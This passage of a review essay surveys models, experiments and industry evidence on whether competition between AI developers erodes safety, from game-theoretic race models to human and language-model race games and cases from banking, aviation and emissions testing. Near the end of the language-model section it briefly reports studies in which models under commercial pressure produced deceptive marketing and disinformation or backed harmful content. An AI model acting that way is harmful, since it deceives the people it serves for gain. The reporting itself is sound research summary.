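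Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Cooperating firms do not always choose the safest course, because under some conditions both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

Pacing in the middle range depends on each firm seeing when the other speeds up. Real labs have internal models that their rivals know little about, so Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's capabilities only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

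With the earlier numbers, their formulas imply that firms would still pace at lags of up to about six months if the hazard is 6 percent a year, and up to just over three years if it is 10 percent. Firms will not pace at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can pace at any lag if it is above the upper one. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

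In Armstrong's race, where teams choose their safety level only once, information increases the danger. When firms can change speed during the race, information also lets them punish a rival that speeds ahead. The version with hidden models is weak in that it assumes a model is harmless until the firm deploys it.

### Three labs in a calibrated race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan builds a numerical model of a race between three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level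 of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab that arrives one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

Two forces make these labs hurry. The first is competition for the prize, which Gan calls the contest. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab's extra speed endangers all three labs but the lab counts only the danger to itself.

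Together, they raise the amount of safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. The total hazard over a full-speed takeoff is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which here sets the same research share for every lab, one more month is worthwhile if it lowers that total by 0.0025, because the only loss is that profits arrive later. A racing lab also worries about losing the prize, which raises the required reduction to 0.0275. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger it causes, the requirement then triples to about 0.083.

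When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they all follow the rule that maximizes their joint profits, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

The racing figures are inputs to the model, only the 69 months and the 6 percent are results, and none of these numbers is an estimate. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose exactly that share. The common rule is extreme, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

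Gan removes the two forces one at a time to see how much each contributes, and the answer depends on the order.

| Removed first | Chance of catastrophe after the first removal | After both | Share of the reduction due to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 75% → 12% | 6% | 91% |
| Hazard externality | 75% → 33% | 6% | 39% |

The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes will take larger risks for the same prize. In a version where the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second and 44 percent on average. Both forces would disappear if there were only one lab, so the split shows which part of competition matters more, not how competition compares with other causes.

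Danger restrains the labs to some extent here too. If safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge each month, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. The labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the chance back up to 66 percent. But danger can also make them hurry. When Gan compresses the takeoff to nine months, keeping the total danger at full speed and the contest unchanged, the labs devote all the computing power they can to capability research, because each month is so dangerous that they gain more by getting through the takeoff quickly. This result depends on the danger ending when the takeoff does.

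One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That fall is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of it comes directly from the restrained lab, which was causing a third of the danger, and the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted. For small changes near an even race, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times as large as what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and they speed up if it is less than three times as large.

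A voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold in Gan's model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond if another lab breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can last in their model because firms watch each other and would respond to a breach by racing.

By the same reasoning, Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab's reward for going faster stays the same. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule on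 speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work. Audits might also show labs that their rivals are not secretly speeding up, a benefit this model leaves out, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all three equally, and none could get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

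### Slowing down while a follower races

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

A slowdown by the leader can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk set by the leader's government makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the total risk from both countries. The ceiling slows the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when systems are most capable. The follower can then catch up at a high level of capability, and Gan assumes that it accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader.

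Other kinds of slowdown lower the total risk instead. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as a joint pause, which reduces it to 27 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other. A 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 7 percent under this assumption, but at 79 percent without it.

Gan also asks how long a joint pause could last if each country can secretly break it. Monitoring catches some breaches, and a country that catches its rival restarts its own programme. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a secret programme catches up and the less time there is to respond. With illustrative values for what each country wants and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both race, cooperation can last 18.9 months.

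Raising the danger above that 40 percent helps the agreement up to a point. At 50 percent, the same formulas allow cooperation to last for more than two years, because each country gains more from avoiding the race and will pay for more monitoring. Above about 53 percent, the agreement fails because a country that caught its rival breaking it would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so the threat to restart is no longer believable.

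### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic. Two rivals are close to AGI, and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize, V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D. The expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I.

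Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 400. Each rival would rather deploy first than second if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 80.

If D doubles to 800, the upper value rises to 212.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which the rivals deploy at an expected loss, but it does not make them deploy for a smaller prize. A more likely catastrophe holds them back a little, because it makes the prize less certain. At π = 0.4, they need a prize worth 25 before they prefer to lead.

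Danger speeds up the race if each developer thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a developer believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. By going first, it expects to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 40 when D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 400. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the system were worth nothing. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium", and it doubles when D doubles. Both rivals can have it at once, although at most one of them can be right about being safer.

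With the original numbers in Tan's formula, a windfall clause would have to give the follower about 47 percent of the prize for the leader to wait as long as would be best for the two together. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the race while both rivals are known to be far from AGI. Close to the finish, monitoring could cause a sprint, because a developer that sees its rival about to deploy has one last chance to deploy first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such sprint, because the firms earn profits continuously and no single moment decides the winner.

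### States that would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that fear of catastrophe could make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each state's own interests. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. If the first state to develop superintelligence raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If it paused to make its system safe, the chance is zero. A state that pauses can still come first, but is less likely to.

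A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. In one of the paper's main cases, if losing to a safe rival is worth nothing and the states are evenly matched, the formulas imply that both states race when C is below 1.6. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

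The risk of catastrophe affects a state's choice here because the state can lower that risk on its own. If it pauses while its rival races, it still has an 18 percent chance of coming first with a safe system, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 12 percent. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to zero.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a moratorium easier to sustain. If the loser still gets 0.3, the limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Suppose the race is unequal, so that one state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, because cutting corners is the weaker state's only real chance of winning.

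Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the range where a moratorium is possible, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These suggest greater concern, but C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If states also expect more from superintelligence than they did in 2023, C may not have risen. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, and that a real government must also win elections, which may lead it to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

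### What a developer expects its rival to do

The pessimistic result in Tan's basic model comes largely from assuming that the rival will accelerate. A developer compares deploying now with letting its rival deploy now, which carries the same risk. The comparison omits the possibility that neither deploys. With a prize of 100 and D = 400, each would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than losing 10 or 80.

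Adding this possibility makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Let q be the probability that the rival will hold back if the developer does. Waiting now exposes the developer to the catastrophe only if the rival goes ahead, so deploying is better only when

πV − I > q(1 − π)D

With the same numbers, the developer waits if it is at least 87.5 percent sure its rival will wait too. If D doubles to 800, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier when a developer believes its choice can influence its rival. If the developer is certain the rival will go ahead (q = 0), D has no effect on its decision.

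Pacing also requires developers to agree about the danger. Under the earlier cutoffs of 5 and 15 percent, a firm that estimates the hazard at 2 percent a year prefers joint racing to joint pacing, so the threat of a future race does not deter it. A rival that estimates the hazard at 10 percent would pace with a competitor that shared its view, but it does better to race against the first firm.

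## Experiments with people in race games

Experiments can show what people do when speed and safety conflict. The models in the last two sections assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most, but people may not decide that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned an evolutionary model like Han and colleagues' into an online game played for money.

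Neither of the main predictions registered before data collection held up. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivalry, including the one in the paper's title, come from exploratory analyses done after these predictions failed.

### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

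Each player represents a company racing a stranger's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a small amount:

| Own choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last. Races last nine rounds on average. The player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

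A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment) multiplied by the share of that player's choices that were unsafe. A loser faces no setback and keeps the round payments.

Here is a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| Round | A | B | A's pay | B's pay | A's total steps | B's total steps |
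|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units, including the prize. Three of A's five choices were unsafe, so the risk of a setback is 36 percent and A's expected payoff is 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6 units.

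A player who is behind in this game has very little to lose. If B had played unsafe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie. B would then have had 58 units and a 36 percent risk of losing them, for an expected payoff of 37.1. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing unsafe in that round would have raised B's expected payoff from 6.6 to 26.7.

Over a race of average length, the paper's formulas give these expected payoffs to players who make the same choice in every round:

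| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by playing unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the other, as in Carlsmith's two-country example. But against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice at the start is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice carries a less than 7 percent chance of a setback.

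### How much the risk mattered

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The evolutionary model behind the game predicts a far sharper response to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with language models, reports that when players imitate success closely, predicted unsafe play falls from 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent to 2 percent at 90 percent.

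The difference between 10 percent and the higher levels is weak evidence that danger restrained people at all. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and ran it with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude and allows for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

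Before the race, the researchers measured each participant's attitude to risk by having them choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. A single choice is a crude measure, but the result doesn't support the idea that unsafe play came mainly from people who like risk.

### Copying and falling behind

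The exploratory regressions estimate how the odds of an unsafe choice vary with what has happened in the race so far. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by e^0.607, or 1.83, which would take a player from a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 65 percent. The fullest version gives these results:

| Factor | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of unsafe play, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
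| Rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| One step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Own first-round choice was unsafe | 0.217 | 0.05–0.1 | 55% |

The rival's last move has the strongest association with what a player does next, and its coefficient is clearly positive in every version of this regression that includes it. If the effect is causal, a safe move makes a safe reply more likely, as well as an unsafe move making an unsafe reply more likely.

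The effect looks less certain in the preregistered regression, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to play unsafe. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have played unsafe throughout because the players kept copying each other, or because two people with the same inclination were paired.

The claim about falling behind needs more qualification. The −0.296 in the table applies only when both players chose safe in the previous round. The regression also includes interaction terms, which let the effect of a lead depend on what the players have just done. Adding them up gives a different figure for each case:

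| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Own choice safe, rival's unsafe | −0.296 + 0.218 = −0.078 |
| Own choice unsafe, rival's safe | −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170 |
| Both unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 + 0.218 − 0.183 = 0.205 |

Players who were behind were more likely than those ahead to play unsafe after a safe choice, but less likely to repeat an unsafe one. The interaction term for this difference (0.466) is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the other two interaction terms are not. In a simpler regression without interactions, the coefficient for being ahead is slightly positive and not significant. The negative effect of being ahead after two safe moves also loses significance if the first-round choice is left out (−0.238, p = 0.113). It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development.

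Falling behind could still affect players' choices without showing up in these data. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the players in front tend to be those who were already choosing unsafe. Pham and colleagues found that winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Controlling for the first-round choice only partly solves this problem. A better test would put some players behind at random, for instance by giving their rivals a head start.

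### What the game leaves out

Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. An unsafe choice also paid 1.4 units more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival did. Some people might have taken the extra money even without a race.

A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the previous section's models hurts every developer. Players might be more careful if their choices could ruin both sides, or they might reason as in Tan's basic model, where the shared loss cancels out.

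Participants played individually for a bonus of at most £5. They had no customers or regulators, and they could not talk to their rivals or make agreements. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against interpreting their coefficients as causal effects. Each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the apparent effect of a rival's last move may partly reflect what happened earlier.

Role-playing exercises give people more freedom. Academics have been developing one called Intelligence Rising since 2019, a tabletop game in which players use cards and dice to act out possible futures of AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games support the worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. However, they are not controlled experiments, and the story may push players towards racing.

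### Experiments that vary competition

Other researchers have compared people under competition with people who were not competing. Several of their tasks involve a choice similar to a lab's decision about how long to test a model, though none of the tasks involves AI.

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had players gather data to work out the right answer, and players could guess quickly or collect more data to improve their accuracy. Those who competed collected less data than those who earned a reward for each correct guess. The study was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the results existed, so the researchers did not pick the main finding afterwards.

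Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, found a similar result with people who could sample uncertain options before choosing one. Under competitive pressure, they stopped after about four samples. According to a University of Basel summary, the shorter search did most harm where rare events mattered. Small samples often miss such events. An event that occurs 5 percent of the time has a 19 percent chance of appearing in four samples, compared with 64 percent in 20. Pre-deployment evaluations can miss rare failures for the same reason. Frey also notes that a short search may be efficient for the competitor, since a rival can take the better option while they are still looking.

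Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues also found in an experiment that people gathered less information when competing than when cooperating (*Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition*). Together, these studies give better evidence than the race game does that competition makes people check less before they act, but none of them shows how large the effect would be in a company.

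The evidence on how people respond to falling behind is mixed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. Few of these involved a repeated technology race, although Daniel Zizzo published a patent-race experiment in 2002. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments that varied how much profit two firms could keep when their technology was equally good, with lower profits meaning stronger competition. Stronger competition led level firms to invest more in research, but firms that were behind invested less, especially when time was short. Research cost those firms money, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's game unsafe development is both faster and better paid, so a player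 who is behind has little reason to give up.

An experiment's results can depend heavily on small differences in its design. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 experimental designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain, so a single experiment provides little evidence about the effect of competition in general.

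### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, who include both Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the race game to seven language models. Each model played against a copy of itself and supplied 60 records of play. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
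| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models also differed widely in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano's play hardly changed with the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices were only weakly related to the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

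These results are a poor guide to how people or labs would behave. A change in the prompt could matter more than the rules of the game. When Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive, going from the most cautious version to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race, because the researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race.

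In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong's model usually predicts that danger increases as teams join. The test is weak because the round payments also changed with the number of players, and each combination of language model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

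Two other studies put language models under commercial pressure outside a race. In one of them, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation.

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models acted as investors choosing which internet memes to back. On average, they picked harmful content 15 percentage points more often when their economic survival was at stake. The pressure led models to drop their caution even though caution was the better strategy, since the ethical agents finished higher overall in competitive tournaments.

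## Competition and safety in other industries

Companies, unlike players in an experiment, have customers and reputations to lose. In other industries, researchers can study thousands of firms, with decades of quality or accident records and rules or locations that expose some firms to more competition than others. AI offers no comparable evidence, because only a handful of labs build the most capable models, and they have not done so for long. Findings from biology, car testing, aviation and banking help identify when competition lowers safety and when it doesn't, but they cannot show what those labs will do.

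### Less time for the most important work

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The teams deposit their results in a public database that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 16,215 of these structures from university and company labs to study whether competition makes scientists rush. They estimated each project's potential, meaning the citations it was likely to attract, from facts the scientists knew before they started.

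A project at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 percent chance of racing another team, compared with 6 percent for one at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential project about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential one, out of a typical 22 months, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter. Projects with more potential attract more rivals, so the most valuable projects are also the most rushed. This pattern is close to the fifth step of the argument about AI labs.

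Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the quality gap between high- and low-potential projects. To check, Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded consortia whose scientists care less about being first and publish only about a fifth of their results. The gap was about 0.26 standard deviations in the consortia and 0.65 in the competing labs. Their preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference, about 0.4.

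A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the threat of a rival, which a race discovered afterwards measures poorly. This is reasonable, but it means the result on quality depends on indirect comparisons.

They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Those who read that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. Their score on a list of quality checks, such as repeating the key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed responded similarly. People may not admit to skipping checks, but the answers suggest that competition reduces the time scientists plan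 to spend much more than the number of checks they plan to make.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also fix a model after release, unless its flaws have already done irreversible harm.

### When customers want a lenient test

Private garages in New York State conduct the emissions tests that cars must pass. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and when a driver left, the garage also lost repair work.

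About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls, and by 0.09 points with the full set. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, an increase of this size means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

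The best evidence of cheating comes from a difference in the emissions test rules for older and newer cars. One way to pass a faulty car is to erase its stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators in its computer. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so this method was harder to use on the newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones. If competition had raised the pass rate by making cars cleaner, the newer cars would have passed more often too.

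Bennett and colleagues also looked at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with more neighbours, and the figures imply that they fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour. The theory does not predict this fall, so the comparison is less convincing than the one between old and new cars.

New garages responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and most of those that closed during the study had been testing cars for less than two years. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspectors in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but this was not enough to remove the effect.

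Bennett and colleagues point to a similar pattern in credit ratings, where bond issuers pay for the ratings. Ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Sunil Chopra and colleagues that used measurements from cars on the road and linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers.

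Competition can also raise quality. Studies reviewed by Bennett and colleagues found that car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals nearby keep more goods in stock. Shoppers notice empty shelves and go elsewhere. The garages were also giving customers what they wanted, but the public breathed dirtier air as a result.

### Firms with something to lose

A company that expects large profits for years to come has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end them. The New York Fed calls the present value of a bank's future profits its franchise value. Suppose a bank can take a gamble that earns 10 with 90 percent probability and otherwise destroys the bank. The expected gain is 9. With a franchise value of 120, the expected loss is 12, so the bank refuses. If competition cuts its franchise value to 60, the expected loss falls to 6 and the gamble becomes worthwhile.

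Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why American banks ran into trouble in the early 1980s. The government insured their deposits at a fixed rate, so a bank paid no more for insurance when it took more risk. Keeley argued that this did little harm while banks had valuable franchises to protect, but that growing competition then removed this restraint on risk-taking. The working-paper version, Keeley (1988), covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Those with more market power held more capital and paid lower risk premiums on large uninsured deposits.

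Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the later evidence and judged it "mixed". They also described how competition could reduce risk. A bank with few competitors can charge higher interest, which leads its borrowers to take bigger risks and default more often. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, tested a related model on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, more competition was associated with a lower risk of bank failure.

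The two sides disagree partly because a bank's safety depends on both its choices and its reserves. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which stronger competition can make banks choose safer loans, because thinner profits leave them closer to failure. The banking system in the model still becomes less stable, because thinner profits absorb fewer losses and banks may have less reason to build up spare capital. An AI lab could likewise become more careful about individual decisions while its spare testing time and monitoring capacity shrank.

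*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examines accident rates at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its expected accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

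This main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own average, so the result is unlikely to arise simply because well-run airlines are both safer and more profitable. In that comparison, the same increase in margin is associated with about 21 percent fewer accidents for small carriers, 14 percent for medium ones and 5 percent for large ones, although the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rose suggests that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to vary their safety spending.

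Rose measured profits rather than competition, and airlines can also lose money because of a recession or expensive fuel. The evidence on competition itself is more reassuring. Rose writes that when the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, many people worried that their good safety record had depended on economic regulation. Rose's accident data show no increase in risk after deregulation. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year to 3.8. Aircraft were becoming safer anyway, so competition may not have contributed to the fall, but the record shows that an industry can become much more competitive without a visible loss of safety, at least when a regulator continues to set minimum safety standards.

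### Drift without a decision

These studies treat safety as something a firm chooses, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that organisations usually become unsafe without anyone choosing it. His *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes daily work as movement within a space with three boundaries. An organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

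Managers push work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from excessive workload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures are constant and tend to push work towards the boundary of safe operation. The organisation gets immediate feedback when it saves money or effort, but little when it becomes less safe, because most shortcuts cause no accident. Rasmussen saw the same migration behind disasters such as the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, and he linked it to cost pressure in aggressively competitive markets.

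Layers of protection can hide the erosion of safety margins. If a chemical plant has four safeguards and one crew skips the first, nothing happens because the other three still work. Another crew may skip the second for the same reason. Each crew sees only its own shortcut, but the danger depends on which safeguards the others have skipped. AI developers who rely on defence in depth can have the same problem. If the evaluation team assumes that monitoring will catch what it misses, and the monitoring team assumes the reverse, both can cut back on their checks without seeing any effect.

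In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people come to accept such changes. NASA's space shuttle used rubber seals to keep hot gas inside its booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they investigated, concluded that the seals had enough margin and continued flying. Later damage looked acceptable because the shuttle had survived similar damage before. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

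Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Budget and schedule pressures had shaped what everyone regarded as normal, and most of those involved believed they were following the rules, so she rejected the view that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. An AI lab would be doing something similar if it released a model with an unexplained test result, saw no harm and accepted a comparable result the next time.

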